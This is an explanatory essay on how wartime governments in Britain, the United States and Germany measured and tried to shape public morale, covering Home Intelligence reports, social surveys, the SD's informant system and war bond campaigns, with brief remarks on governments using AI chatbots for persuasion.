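# Wartime morale management and what it teaches about government persuasion with AI

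## What was morale, and who was charged with managing it?

Wartime morale management is a government's effort to find out how its own people feel about a war and to keep them contributing to it. It became a regular function of the state in the two world wars. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944), a discussion pamphlet for American soldiers, traces the change to the scale of modern fighting. Mobilising 1 per cent of the population had once been considered a great effort, but states could now mobilise 10 per cent, and each man in the field needed perhaps half a dozen workers behind him. A government that depends on the labour and savings of nearly everyone has good reason to check whether people are still willing to contribute.

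Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan all tried to steer opinion at home and left a long record of successes and failures. That record matters again because a government can now use AI to gauge the public mood and to argue with citizens individually.

### Morale and public opinion

The most useful definition of morale comes from Home Intelligence, the division of Britain's Ministry of Information that tracked public feeling from 1940 to 1944 and had to report on morale every week. *Home Morale and Public Opinion*, written by a physician on the division's staff and dated 1 October 1941, drew together a year's conclusions. It defined morale as the "state of conduct and behaviour of an individual or a group", so an observer must judge morale by what people do and how they do it, not by what they think or say. The distinction mattered especially in Britain, where admirable behaviour often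 came with "a veritable wail of grumbles". The paper added that pessimists by temperament often made the most reliable soldiers.

Good war morale meant that people were prepared to keep going until final victory, whatever sacrifices it required. The author offered four signs of it. The public had readily accepted the compulsory fire-watching order, which made civilians take turns watching for incendiary bombs. People had asked for a higher income tax before the last budget. They now wanted the Ministry of Labour to use its powers to conscript women, and both workers and managers complained that they were not yet working "all out".

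Of the four signs, only fire-watching is conduct; the other three are things people said, which an observer should distrust under the definition. The mistake is understandable because an office receives complaints and demands without looking for them, but has to send someone out to count behaviour.

The same document defines public opinion as "the integrated result of expressed private opinion", in which opposite opinions persist side by side rather than cancel out. Public opinion is the views people express, whereas morale is how far they keep acting for a common effort, so opinion may be gloomy while morale is good. Officials could often infer the state of morale from public opinion, but only with great care, because the two seldom moved together. Grumbling was loudest when the war seemed to be going well and stopped when the news was bad, so a minister who took it as a sign of failing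 morale would have been misled.

What did morale depend on? The author put material factors first:

- food and warmth
- work, and enough rest from it
- a safe place to return to after a spell of danger
- security for dependants

Four beliefs came after these: that victory was possible, that everyone was sacrificing equally, that leaders were efficient and honest, and that the war was necessary and just. Morale management is therefore broader than propaganda. It covers how a government measures the public mood and uses messages or policy to change it. Providing hot food after an air raid is as much a part of it as showing a film.

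The author's one firm piece of advice on messages was that the British public, given the relevant facts, would accept explanations but not exhortations. An exhortation urges people to feel or behave in some way without giving them new facts. The advice was the judgement of a well-placed official who had read many reports, and nobody had tested it. The author admitted that such generalisations had many exceptions, and ended by claiming that nothing yet suggested an enemy could defeat the British by any means short of extermination, a claim based more on patriotism than on evidence.

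### The offices in the United States, Britain and Germany

The United States set up its first such office a week after it entered the First World War. In *Executive Order 2594*, Wilson (1917) created the Committee on Public Information, made up of three cabinet secretaries and a civilian chairman, the journalist George Creel. Its job, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Committee on Public Information*, was to release government news, sustain morale and run voluntary press censorship. The final report of the Committee on Public Information (1920) claims 75 million pamphlets and 75,000 volunteer speakers, the Four Minute Men, who addressed cinema audiences during the intermission. It also claims 755,190 speeches, but exact reports cover only 505,190 of them, and headquarters estimated the rest.

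Creel denied that the Committee was an agency of censorship. Newspapers received a card of 18 requests about military secrets, none of them backed by law. But the Committee did have a role in censoring what crossed the country's borders. The State Department's *Executive Order No. 2729–A* (1917) gave its chairman a seat on the board that censored mail, cable and radio traffic with foreign countries, and the Committee could also stop the export of films that it thought misrepresented American life. Its domestic work ended with the Armistice of November 1918, and the government abolished it in August 1919.

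Britain's Ministry of Information began work on 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war. The historian Henry Irving describes a department with several conflicting tasks. It issued official news, censored news of military value and produced propaganda for home and abroad. It also had a vaguely worded duty to monitor public opinion, which made it increasingly answerable for morale.

The Ministry started badly. On 11 September 1939 it sent police to seize whole print runs of newspapers and stop trains leaving London, to suppress the news that the army was in France, then cleared the same news later that night. Military History Matters' *Information at War* (2026), a review of the new Oxford history of the Ministry, describes this episode and reports that the Ministry had more than 7,000 staff by 1944 and produced about 1,800 official films. It censored the BBC as well as the press,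 though the BBC guarded the independence of its news and often argued with the censors. For a time the government took news and censorship away from the Ministry. Brendan Bracken, its fourth minister in two years, steadied it from July 1941. It closed at the end of March 1946.

When the United States went to war again, it separated persuasion from censorship. It created the Office of Censorship first, in December 1941. *Executive Order 8985* (1941, GAIC text) gave the office's director absolute discretion over communications crossing the border, while the government only asked the domestic press and radio to withhold certain military details. On 13 June 1942, Franklin Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9182* merged several agencies into the Office of War Information.

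The new office had power over the federal government but very little authority outside it. Its director could issue binding directives to federal departments on war information, cut their publicity, and approve or refuse every radio and film programme they sponsored. To reach the public, the office relied on private press, radio, film and advertising, whose "generous contribution" President Truman acknowledged in the statement announcing its abolition (Truman Library, 1945). It could also monitor public opinion through its own Surveys Division and Bureau of Intelligence, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

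Germany created its propaganda ministry in peacetime. The *Decree Establishing the Reich Ministry for Public Enlightenment and Propaganda* (Hindenburg and Hitler, 1933) gave it the purpose of "enlightening and propagandizing the population" about government policy. Two days later its minister, Joseph Goebbels, was franker with the press, saying that the regime would not be content with 52 per cent of the people behind it and meant to work on the rest "until they have capitulated to us" (*Two Speeches on the Tasks of the Reich Ministry*, Goebbels, 1933).

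According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia entry *Ministry of Propaganda and Public Enlightenment*, Goebbels's ministry directly oversaw radio, film, newsreels, theatre and music. It sent newspapers daily directives on what they could print and how. The registers of journalists excluded Jews, and a journalist who ignored instructions risked dismissal or being sent to a concentration camp. But Hitler let Goebbels's rivals keep their own propaganda offices, and Goebbels shared control of the press with two other Nazi officials.

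The SS, the Nazi organisation under Heinrich Himmler, did much of the regime's monitoring of public opinion. From 1938 its intelligence service, the Sicherheitsdienst (SD), sent secret reports on the popular mood to SS, state and party leaders. From December 1939 the reports were titled *Meldungen aus dem Reich* ("Reports from the Reich"). De Gruyter Brill's *Stimmungs- und Lageberichte* (2023), a database of the surviving texts, describes a standard layout of up to six subjects, from general mood to the economy and public health. The reports appeared three times a week at first and twice a week from May 1940. Regular reporting stopped in the summer of 1944.

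Of the bodies described here, the SD most closely combined the study of public opinion with the power to arrest people for their opinions. In September 1939 the regime placed the SD, the criminal police and the Gestapo, its political police, under a single head office, according to the USHMM's *The Security Police (SiPo)*. The USHMM also records that units of the SD and the Security Police perpetrated many of the crimes of the Holocaust.

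### The cycle, and what it served

Despite their differences, these governments followed a similar cycle of measuring the public mood, changing the message or the policy, and measuring again. This was new in Britain. MOI Digital's *User Guide* to the Home Intelligence files explains that before the war, ministers learned about public opinion from newspapers and members of Parliament. The wartime reports went round the whole government, and their readers used them to write better campaigns and to find out which parts of wartime life troubled people most, so that someone could fix them. Departments could also commission statistical studies from a sister organisation, the Wartime Social Survey.

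The Ministry of Information's 1941 review contains both kinds of response, changing the message and changing conditions. Home Intelligence had picked up doubts about industrialists' war profits, and the review recommended explaining better how the Excess Profits Tax worked. People had also resented the rich because they could eat in restaurants without using up their rations, but those complaints declined once the food situation improved.

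Roosevelt's order built the same loop into the Office of War Information, which had to study information about the war effort and advise agencies on how best to keep the public informed. Otto Ohlendorf, who ran the SD's home service, described his work similarly at Nuremberg, testifying that it consisted of observing the effects of official measures and finding out how people reacted to them (transcript at PHDN, 1946). Ohlendorf had also commanded one of the SS killing units in the East and had good reason to present his office as a detached research bureau, but the surviving reports do cover those subjects.

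Creel's Committee had only the beginnings of a feedback loop. It asked its speakers and other local leaders to report special conditions in their districts, but mostly it counted its own output in speeches, pamphlets and newspaper columns. It could not tell from these figures whether anyone had changed their mind.

Much of this work served what may be called cooperative goals, which a government presents as shared by everyone and which need wide compliance to succeed. Typical examples are rationing, saving and immunisation. An appeal to save fuel can withstand a few households ignoring it, but coal will run short if a million do. The National Archives' *Records of the Office of War Information* lists campaigns for war bonds, fuel conservation, salvage, food production, rationing, the recruitment of women, industrial safety and the prevention of forest fires. The Four Minute Men had campaigned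 on similar subjects in 1917 and 1918, including Liberty Loans (government war bonds), the Red Cross, income tax and draft registration.

The word "presents" matters in that definition because a government can describe almost any aim as a common one, whether or not the people concerned share it. In 1917 the Four Minute Men spoke on food conservation in July, on "What Our Enemy Really Is" in September, and on a food pledge at the start of November. The speakers, the theatres and the government slide that introduced them stayed the same. Goebbels also described his task as uniting the nation.

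### Language models, and how to measure an effect

A government that wants to run this loop today can use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers build one by training a computer program to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The training process slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers after each error, and eventually the program can write fluently on almost any subject. Developers then train the model further, rewarding some kinds of reply and penalising others, until it answers questions and follows instructions.

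Making such a model argue a case takes little skill. The operator writes an instruction that comes before the conversation and that the user ordinarily does not see. It might tell the model, for example, to recommend the savings scheme, rely on certain figures and answer objections politely. A developer with more time can train the model to argue the case by scoring many replies on how far they move people towards the desired view, then adjusting the model to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. A government can do either with its own chatbot, or pay or compel a company to do it. The persuasion is overt if citizens can see both the aim and the source of the argument, and covert if either is hidden from them.

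An AI model can write a new answer to each person's objection, unlike a poster, which had the same text for everybody. Officials can also use the technology to monitor public opinion by having it sort a million letters or online posts by grievance.

The hard part of persuasion, by poster or chatbot, is knowing whether it worked. British complaints about restaurant diners fell after the food situation improved, but they might have fallen anyway, perhaps because people had grown used to seeing them. To rule that out, researchers need a control group of people who resemble the audience in every relevant way but do not receive the message. The surest way to get one is to assign people to the two groups at random. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, is then the effect of the message.

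Researchers state that difference in one of two common units. Suppose that 40 per cent of the control group intend to have a vaccination, against 45 per cent of those who talked to a chatbot. The effect is 5 percentage points. (It is also a rise of one eighth, or 12.5 per cent, which sounds larger and describes the same result.)

When people answer on a scale, such as 0 to 100, researchers often divide the difference in averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread. If the standard deviation is 25 and the average rises by 5, the effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 58 per cent of it. Readers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales. However, it does not measure whether anyone acted differently,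 and under the 1941 definition only action counts as morale.

A wartime ministry could not easily keep half a country from hearing a broadcast. Historians and economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which chance or circumstance, rather than a researcher, exposed groups to different conditions. For example, hills may block a radio signal from one valley but not the next, so that otherwise similar neighbours hear different things. The comparison is reliable only if the neighbours really are similar. If the valley with good reception was also richer, or had always voted differently, researchers may attribute to the radio a difference that had another cause.

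## How did governments measure the public mood, and could the measures be trusted?

Home Intelligence began reporting on morale on 18 May 1940, as the German army drove towards the Channel. Its staff wrote a report every day except Sunday until the end of September, then one a week. At first they took information from almost anyone who had it. The Ministry of Information's *Weekly Report* (1940) of 8 October lists 24 sources, including chief constables, postal censors, the newsagents W.H. Smith and the managers of Granada cinemas. Ministry of Information records show that the first contacts in southern England were tax officers nominated by the Inland Revenue, to whom people probably spoke less freely than to others.

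### How Home Intelligence made its weekly report

By 1942 the division had a settled routine. The Ministry of Information's *How the Weekly Report Is Made*, a secret paper of 6 April, describes it from start to finish. Each civil defence region had an officer for the work, and London had three. Their official title was Senior Assistant Officer, because the division avoided the word "intelligence" in case people thought it was watching individuals.

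Each officer recruited between 200 and 400 unpaid contacts, spread across the region roughly in line with population. The officer had to know each contact personally and know that they were level-headed, and usually spent at least an hour explaining the job to them. Contacts also had to meet many people every day through their work. They included doctors, clergymen, shopkeepers, publicans, trade union officials, bank managers and factory welfare workers. Officers told contacts to report other people's opinions, not their own.

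Every week the officer contacted part of the list by telephone, letter or interview. Officers asked broad questions about how people were taking the war and the news, whether any particular difficulties had arisen, and whether there was much praise or criticism. They avoided leading questions so as not to stir up complaints that nobody had yet voiced. Each officer aimed for at least 30 reports a week, or at least 390 across the country, and often received many more. By December 1944, 300 contacts in the North Midland region were sending in about 80 reports a week, according to the Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Department*, a history of the Nottingham office.

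The officer then wrote a summary, leaving out any claim without a good deal of evidence behind it, and sent it to London by express train. Three trained staff checked the thirteen regional summaries against one another and against weekly reports from the postal censors, reports from chief constables, the BBC's listener research and material from voluntary societies. The director or deputy director reviewed their draft alongside all the original reports, and the other then reassessed the result. All this took less than 48 hours, because the Ministry wanted to correct misunderstandings while the news was still fresh. The division gave this haste as its reason for not expressing opinion in exact numbers.

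The Ministry of Information openly acknowledged many of the weaknesses in its morale reports. Its staff had no absolute scale for morale and could only compare one week with another. Because people tended to grumble and take good work for granted, the reports could seem gloomier than the country was. Many people never put their feelings into clear words, and staff who tried to do so for them might distort what they meant. Each report also combined everyone's complaints, so it contained more than any one person was likely to have.

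Each source had its own biases or limitations. Most of the outgoing mail that the censors read was bound for Ireland, and the question of the Irish ports stayed prominent in their reports long after the average Englishman had lost interest in it. One eloquent member could sway a whole local committee, and the Ministry of Information historian in Nottingham recalled that committee members tended to pass off personal grievances as the opinion of many. Police reports arrived late and were hard to weigh without knowing who had written them. The BBC's research was very exact but slow.

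The division was less careful about subjects missing from the report. It told readers they could safely assume that these were not widely criticised. That assumption was safe only if people voiced their criticisms to somebody on the list. A worker with a grievance against the factory manager might well have kept it from the manager, the doctor and the parson.

### Did agreement between the regions prove anything?

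The division said that the thirteen regional reports usually agreed, although the officers had no chance to collaborate. It thought this was "perhaps the most convincing evidence" that its overall report was valid.

Agreement of this kind rules out some errors but not others. Suppose each region's estimate of support for a policy is the true figure plus a local error and an error shared by all regions. If the local errors are independent and typically about 6 percentage points, averaging thirteen regions reduces them to 6 ÷ √13, or about 1.7 points. But if every region also overstates support by 10 points, because all of them rely on the same sorts of contact, the average will still be 10 points too high, however closely the thirteen officers agree.

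The officers had many ways to make the same mistake. All had taken the same training course, recruited contacts from the same occupations and asked much the same questions. Their contacts read the same national newspapers and could easily have mistaken a newspaper's view of public opinion for something they had heard. Some of the agreement between the officers' reports also came from the method, since officers were discouraged from sending in purely local matters and staff in London cut claims without substantial support. The agreement is therefore good evidence that no single officer was inventing things, but much weaker evidence that the country thought what the reports described.

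The division made the same mistake with numbers. In January 1942 the British Institute of Public Opinion, the counterpart of George Gallup's American institute, found that 6 per cent of its British sample had visited the United States. Critics thought the figure too high and doubted the rest of the poll. The Institute asked again in July and got the same figure. The Ministry of Information's *Survey results for July 1942* (1942) treats this as confirmation, because a chance error was so unlikely to occur twice. But if the Institute's interviewers approached too many well-travelled people in January, they probably did so in July as well. Only an outside check, such as passenger records, could have shown whether the figure was right.

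### Overheard talk, diaries and samples

Home Intelligence could compare its contacts' impressions with two kinds of research. Mass-Observation was a private organisation founded in 1937 by the anthropologist Tom Harrisson, the poet Charles Madge and the film-maker Humphrey Jennings. Its volunteers kept diaries, and its observers wrote down what strangers said in pubs and on the street. The Wartime Social Survey, set up in 1940, sent paid interviewers to ask a fixed list of questions at a sample of homes.

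Mass-Observation's volunteers were self-selected. Many said they had joined to take part in a collective intellectual effort or to understand the crisis they were living through, and some admitted that they were lonely and wanted to unburden themselves (Jeffery, 2024). Jeffery connects the organisation with a wider movement that appealed especially to teachers, clerks, technicians and civil servants. A diary from such a person can show how someone felt frightened, bored and patriotic in one afternoon, but not how many other people felt the same. Historians have nevertheless used the archive in growing numbers, and Summerfield (1985), in *Mass-Observation*, contrasts its intimate detail with the tidier government surveys and polls.

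Home Intelligence used Mass-Observation's work but had serious doubts about it. In *Home Front Propaganda*, a Ministry of Information paper for the Ministry's own planners, the division called Mass-Observation's interpretations brilliant and at times extremely valuable. But it said that people in overheard conversations seldom talked about what the researcher wanted to know. They discussed their health, their neighbours and the weather, and rarely if ever a Ministry poster. They also hid their feelings or played to their listeners. If an observer joined in, anything he said might influence the answer. When Mass-Observation conducted formal interviews, its samples were small. One study of government publicity covered 972 people, split equally between London, Worcester and a group of Kentish villages.

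These are fair criticisms, and several apply to Home Intelligence's own contacts, who were also reporting casual talk from memory. Mass-Observation at least recorded some behaviour, including how many people carried gas masks. Home Intelligence thought it dangerous to infer morale from those counts, even though its own definition made conduct the test of morale. People might leave a gas mask at home simply because they thought a gas attack unlikely.

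The Social Survey could measure how many people held an opinion and which groups held it. In August 1940 it asked people what they thought of Britain's food blockade of German-controlled countries. The Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) for 22 August records that 82 per cent approved, 3 per cent disapproved and 14 per cent had no opinion. Approval was 90 per cent among men and 72 per cent among women, mainly because more women had no opinion. A contact's letter saying that "most people" supported the blockade would not have shown that difference.

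Surveys could also show which official messages people remembered. In the Wartime Social Survey's *Public Attitudes Towards Government Instructions* (1942), 72.4 per cent of those asked could name at least one thing that the government wanted them to do. Salvage was the most common answer, at 31 per cent, while only about 5 per cent mentioned carrying a gas mask. Repeated polls could show how much opinion had changed. The Ministry of Information's *British Institute of Public Opinion Results* (1943) reported that 75 per cent were satisfied with the government's conduct of the war in June 1943, up from between 40 and 50 per cent before November 1942. Surveys and polls took longer than telephoning a shopkeeper, and they covered only the questions that someone had thought to ask.

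### "Cooper's Snoopers"

On 25 July 1940 the *Daily Herald* revealed that the Ministry was sending interviewers from house to house, and claimed that the public often reacted violently to having its morale questioned. The next day its editor called them "Cooper's Snoopers", after Duff Cooper, the minister of information. The *Daily Sketch* joined in, warning of "the shadow of the Gestapo", and the *Observer* doubted that a British mind could have produced the idea.

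It was a bad time to be found asking such questions. Courts had been convicting people for defeatist remarks, and the Ministry had just run the Silent Column, a campaign urging the public not to pass on rumours. Householders had reason to wonder what would happen if they gave the wrong answer.

Cooper first defended the Survey at question time. Hansard's *War Time Social Survey* records him saying that it employed about 60 people and never passed on names or addresses, even to his own Ministry. The government needed it because the usual signs of opinion had disappeared. There had been no general election for five years, and the parties had suspended their normal conflict.

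The House debated the matter on 1 August, and Sir Archibald Southby led the attack on the canvass, according to Hansard (1940). He called it an invasion of privacy and said that householders could not tell whether they had to answer. He thought that MPs and the press already knew what people were thinking. He also argued that asking questions is a way to influence people. He said that investigators in Germany had begun by asking a man which newspaper he read and then told him to read another.

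Southby also objected on statistical grounds that the American magazine *Literary Digest* had polled the public before the 1936 presidential election and picked the loser. Sir Derrick Gunston replied that the magazine had taken a straw vote, not a balanced cross-section. Sir Richard Acland added that it had gathered some two million answers and been wildly wrong, while Gallup had used a tiny fraction of that number and named the winner. Gunston then described an American survey in which 54.9 per cent of the first 500 people answered "No", against 55.5 per cent of the full 30,000. He put the gap at .06 per cent, but it was 0.6 of a percentage point. Even that small a gap was partly luck, since a random sample of 500 will often miss by 2 points and occasionally by more than 4. But he was right that a small, well-chosen sample is more accurate than an enormous, badly chosen one.

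Acland also explained why ministers should not rely on the letters they received. He said that more than a quarter of letters to newspapers came on headed notepaper, which fewer than one person in a hundred owned. One newspaper's letters ran fifty to one in favour of Neville Chamberlain, the former prime minister, leaving the government, while the survey figure was three to one. People who write in or post online are self-selected, so counting more of them does not make them representative of the public.

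Cooper told the House that only 2 per cent of those visited had objected to being surveyed. Acland quoted figures from the *Daily Mail*: 2 per cent slammed the door, 10 per cent did not answer the questions and 88 per cent were willing to talk. He also said that a commercial research firm had conducted 80 interviews that morning without hearing a cross word.

Home Intelligence also investigated the public's reaction to the row. The Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) for 3 August noted some mistrust of "house visitors" in Clapham, confusion around Reading and a widespread belief that the affair was a newspaper stunt. Two days later it concluded that the controversy had passed most people by, and that most of those with an opinion favoured the "snoopers". But Home Intelligence was reporting on criticism of its own work, and people who resented official questions were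 unlikely to tell an official so. People may also have become less tolerant when questioned repeatedly. According to Ministry of Information figures, 22 per cent of the mothers approached for a second survey refused.

People could also resist a survey without refusing to take part. *The People Who Write to Us* (Payling, 2020) studied complaints about a government health survey that ran from 1943 to 1952. Most people cooperated, and the written complaints came largely from middle-class households. Some people, however, misled the interviewer or withheld information. A survey organisation can count refusals, but it will record a polite, untrue answer as a successful interview.

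Cooper's defence was not wholly candid. When one MP suggested gathering opinion through nurses, Cooper replied that using people with other jobs to do such work for the state was "one of the most dangerous things that could happen". Yet his own staff were already telephoning doctors, clergymen and hospital almoners in London every day to gather opinion. He also said the Ministry had applied to Mass-Observation only "once or twice" for statistics, although Home Intelligence had commissioned it to study morale. The division was also using postal censorship and, according to the University of Edinburgh, telephone intercepts. Critics attacked the interviewers who went door to door and explained what they wanted, but did not notice the division's more secretive methods.

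The Survey was also less independent than it sounded. It operated under an outside research institute, but Cooper told MPs a week later that Home Intelligence officers chose the questions in consultation with the Survey's senior officials (Hansard, 1940).

Acland had supported the Survey on the condition that the whole House could see its results. He said that Goebbels also collected information about opinion, using it to work out where to aim his propaganda, and that the British government could legitimately use such research only if it met this condition. Cooper would not publish the reports but agreed to show them to any MP who came to the Ministry, and he was still pointing MPs to that arrangement in June 1941 (Hansard, 1941). The arrangement covered the Social Survey, but Home Intelligence's own reports stayed secret.

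The other changes were modest. Later in August an MP asked for interviewers to show householders a letter of authorisation, and Cooper passed the idea to the Survey for consideration (Hansard, 1940). The subjects that the Survey covered changed more. Payling describes the government turning from opinion polling to finding facts. By September 1941 a junior minister was assuring the House that the Survey existed to inform departments and not to help the public "ventilate grievances" (Hansard, 1941). Between February 1942 and October 1943 the Survey conducted forty inquiries connected with food, which were useful to the Ministry of Food and much less likely to embarrass the government.

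### American polling, and the effect of the interviewer

Franklin Roosevelt avoided a similar row by keeping his polling private. From 1940 Hadley Cantril, a psychologist who ran the Office of Public Opinion Research at Princeton University, sent confidential results to the White House. He used Gallup's interviewers, and Gerard Lambert, a wealthy businessman, later helped pay for the work. Before Pearl Harbor, Cantril repeatedly asked Americans whether it was more important to stay out of the war or to help Britain, even at the risk of being drawn in. Because he kept the wording the same, Roosevelt could track opinion from month to month.

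In his memoir, *The Human Dimension* (1967), Cantril wrote that, as far as he knew, Roosevelt never gave up a goal because the public opposed it, and instead used the polls to find out how to win people over faster. This is close to the use that Acland had feared, and Congress received no offer like Cooper's to show members the results.

The Office of War Information also ran large surveys, and its researchers disagreed about how to interview people. One group used short questionnaires with fixed answers, which the National Opinion Research Center in Denver put to national samples. Another, under the psychologist Rensis Likert at the Department of Agriculture, preferred long conversations with open questions. Fixed answers were quicker to count, but open ones gave people's reasons and sometimes showed that they had misunderstood the question. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, asked to mediate,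 proposed open interviews to discover what mattered to people, then a questionnaire to count how many shared each concern, then more open interviews to explain puzzling results. Home Intelligence had set out a similar division of labour in *Home Front Propaganda*, in which its regional officers would find the possible objections to a campaign and the Social Survey would measure how common each one was.

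Neither kind of interview solves a problem that the independent MP A.P. Herbert had raised in the "snoopers" debate, when he kept asking whether people would answer a government representative as frankly as they answered someone selling soup. American researchers found that the interviewer's identity could matter a great deal. Daniel Katz's *Do Interviewers Bias Poll Results?* (1942) found that working-class interviewers in poorer districts of Pittsburgh heard more support for organised labour than the white-collar interviewers whom polling firms usually employed.

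The interviewer's race had a still larger effect. In Memphis in 1942, Black and white interviewers asked comparable groups of Black residents whether it was more important to concentrate on beating the Axis or to make democracy work better at home. Roughly six in ten chose beating the Axis when the interviewer was white, but only about four in ten did when the interviewer was Black (Herbert Hyman et al., *Interviewing in Social Research*, 1954). In a segregated Southern city, a Black resident had good reason to give a white stranger the patriotic answer. An official who saw only the white interviewers' results would have greatly overestimated support for the war effort.

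British researchers noticed something similar but did not test it in this way. LSHTM's *Dealing with the 'Don't Knows' in public opinion and public health surveys* reports that more men than women seemed embarrassed during a 1944 inquiry into the campaign against venereal disease, and that the Survey attributed this to its interviewers usually being women. Class may also have mattered. Hansard (1940) gives the interviewers' pay as £4 19s to £6 a week, while Jeffery puts the average manual wage in the late 1930s at between £3 and £4. Many of Home Intelligence's contacts, such as doctors and bank managers, ranked even further above the people they reported on. If workers softened their opinions in front of such people, they would have done so in all thirteen regions.

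### The German reports

In Germany the SD, the SS intelligence service, tracked the public mood through tens of thousands of confidential informants rather than open surveys. Most were unpaid, and many were professionals, officials or party members. They noted what colleagues, customers and fellow passengers said. Local offices summarised their notes, regional offices combined the summaries, and Otto Ohlendorf's staff in Berlin edited the national report.

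On paper this resembles Home Intelligence's method, down to the choice of well-placed contacts, but a careless remark could put the speaker in danger. A 1934 law made malicious comments about the regime a crime, and wartime courts could impose the death penalty for undermining the war effort. People learned to speak openly only to those they trusted.

Historians still use the reports, with care. Ian Kershaw, in *Popular Opinion and Political Dissent in the Third Reich* (1983), drew on them alongside reports from other officials and the exiled opposition, and allowed for the speakers' fear and the reporters' motives. Fear mostly biased the evidence toward approval. Someone who praised Hitler in a shop may have meant it or been protecting himself, so recorded enthusiasm proves little. Complaining was risky, so the complaints that reached Berlin are probably only part of what people thought.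 But the reports could also overstate discontent, because an SD officer who disliked a policy could attribute his own criticism to "the population", which was safer than signing it.

After the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, SD reports described growing disbelief in official news. Goebbels, who was responsible for much of that news, complained in his diary that the SD was passing on ordinary grumbling and sending it to too many offices. His regional propaganda offices also reported on the public mood, but they answered to him. That summer the SD replaced *Meldungen aus dem Reich* with a series for a smaller readership.

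The new series lasted about a year. Martin Bormann, who ran the Nazi party's central office, thought the reports were defeatist, and they often criticised the party officials he was responsible for. In 1944 he barred those officials from working for the SD, and Robert Ley did the same in the German Labour Front, which had replaced the trade unions.

### When bad news reached the top

Bad news could be lost at several stages before it affected a decision, starting with the original conversation. People in Britain seldom got into trouble for telling a shopkeeper that the government was incompetent, but this freedom had limits even after the prosecutions of 1940. According to the Ministry of Information history, the Nottingham office passed rumours to a security officer, who sometimes asked permission to make further inquiries. A contact who knew this might have spoken more carefully.

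The people compiling the report also had to be free to record what they heard. Home Intelligence belonged to the Ministry whose publicity it assessed, but it did not run the campaigns and had no need to defend them. It could tell the Ministry's planners, in *Home Front Propaganda*, that there was little evidence that campaigns to change the public's state of mind had any appreciable effect. The SD was independent of Goebbels, so it could report that people disbelieved him. But the men it offended were powerful enough to cut off its readers and then its informants.

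A report was harder to suppress when it had many readers. In September 1940 Home Intelligence distributed about 100 copies, a quarter of them outside the Ministry, so other departments could see complaints that the minister might have preferred to keep to himself. Even so, Home Intelligence had to show that the reports were worth producing. In 1943 and 1944 Cyril Radcliffe, the Ministry's senior official, asked readers whether they were useful, an inquiry listed in The National Archives' *Enquiry into the value of Home Intelligence weekly reports*. The weekly series was discontinued before the war ended, and a local official was notified in a letter of 20 December 1944, catalogued as Hull City Archives' *Letter regarding Home Intelligence reports*.

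Finally, the findings were useful only if somebody acted on them. Southby had told the House that if the Ministry's research were any good, it would have revealed how much people disliked the Silent Column. Cooper replied, according to Hansard, that it had. Home Intelligence had advised against the campaign, he said, and "I regret to say now that their advice was overlooked". By then the campaign had already collapsed under criticism from the public, the press and MPs, who had no better information than Home Intelligence but whom the minister could not ignore.

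## Which campaigns changed what people did?

Home Intelligence doubted that publicity could do much to change the public's state of mind. Campaigns that asked for a definite act, such as buying a bond or having a child immunised, are easier to judge because somebody counted the results. But a count does not show why people acted. The US Treasury's war bond totals include people who bought because they were earning more, because a foreman was watching or because the Allies had just landed in Normandy, as well as those persuaded by a poster.

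### War bonds and the personal request

A war bond was a loan from the buyer to the government. American savings bonds paid 2.9 per cent interest after ten years, though owners could cash them in sooner, according to the La Crosse Public Library's account of the bond drives in that Wisconsin city. The bonds helped pay for the war. They also limited price rises, because wages had risen while shops had little to sell, and the bonds took up money that people would otherwise have spent.

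To sell war bonds, the Treasury combined regular payroll deductions with short national drives, and businesses donated more than $180 million of advertising, according to Duke University Libraries' *Loans & Bonds*. Adatto's *Saving for Democracy* gives totals of 85 million buyers and $185.7 billion. That is nearly $2,200 a buyer, or about a year's average pay. The Treasury was asking people to put only 10 per cent of their income into bonds, so banks and companies must have supplied much of the money.

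A war loan drive could easily beat its target without much change in what ordinary people did with their wages. Time reported subscriptions of $18.5 billion to the Second War Loan in April 1943, against a goal of $13 billion, but only about $2.5 billion came from individuals. The Treasury aimed its third drive, that September, at the "little man". Its publicity staff even obtained a plug from Stalin, according to Time's *FISCAL* report. Yet only about $2 billion of the $17 billion subscribed went into bonds designed for small purchasers. Time thought the main reason was that people were paying $5 billion in taxes at the same time.

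The Treasury had Likert's survey group at the Department of Agriculture interview national samples of the public about the bond drives to find out who was buying and why. Dorwin Cartwright, a psychologist who had worked on this research, drew general lessons from it in *Some Principles of Mass Persuasion* (1949). Nearly everyone knew a drive was on, and most people approved of bonds, but far fewer bought extra ones. People whom a volunteer had asked in person were much more likely to buy than those who had only seen or heard the publicity.

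That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of asking, because volunteers did not choose people at random. Many canvassed factories and offices, where people had steady wages, and they had little reason to spend time on households they expected to refuse. Someone who bought a bond from a volunteer might also remember the request better than someone who brushed it off. Still, according to Pooley's *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (2023), Lazarsfeld had found in other research that media campaigns to change people's minds tended not to work by themselves and that face-to-face persuasion was much more effective.

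Cartwright explained the gap between knowing and buying by setting out what must happen before a message leads to action. The message must first reach the person's eyes or ears, which is difficult because people decide from a quick impression whether to pay attention and tend to screen out whatever might unsettle their views. They must then accept it as part of what they believe, and they must see the proposed act as a way to reach a goal they already have, such as bringing a son home sooner. Even then, they may do nothing, because other motives always compete for the same time and money, and the motive to buy must be the strongest at a particular moment.

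Cartwright thought a campaign could help get people to act by being specific about the act and the time, and by putting them in a situation where they had to decide. The slogan "Buy war bonds" does none of this. When a volunteer comes to the workbench and asks a worker to buy an extra $100 bond today, the act and the time are specific, and a worker who does not want to buy has to say so.

The people running the drives saw the surveys, and the planning document *War savings bonds* based its recommendations for the seventh drive on them. But the secretary of the Treasury, Henry Morgenthau, also relied on his own judgment. According to meeting minutes in Morgenthau's *Diary* (1943), Ted Gamble, who ran the bond campaign, suggested "Let's get it over" as the next slogan because a survey had found that people mostly wanted things to move faster. Morgenthau thought it sounded "a little soapy" and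 wanted to keep "Back the Attack". By Cartwright's reasoning, the choice mattered little because neither slogan told people what to buy, when, or from whom.

### Kate Smith's radio marathon

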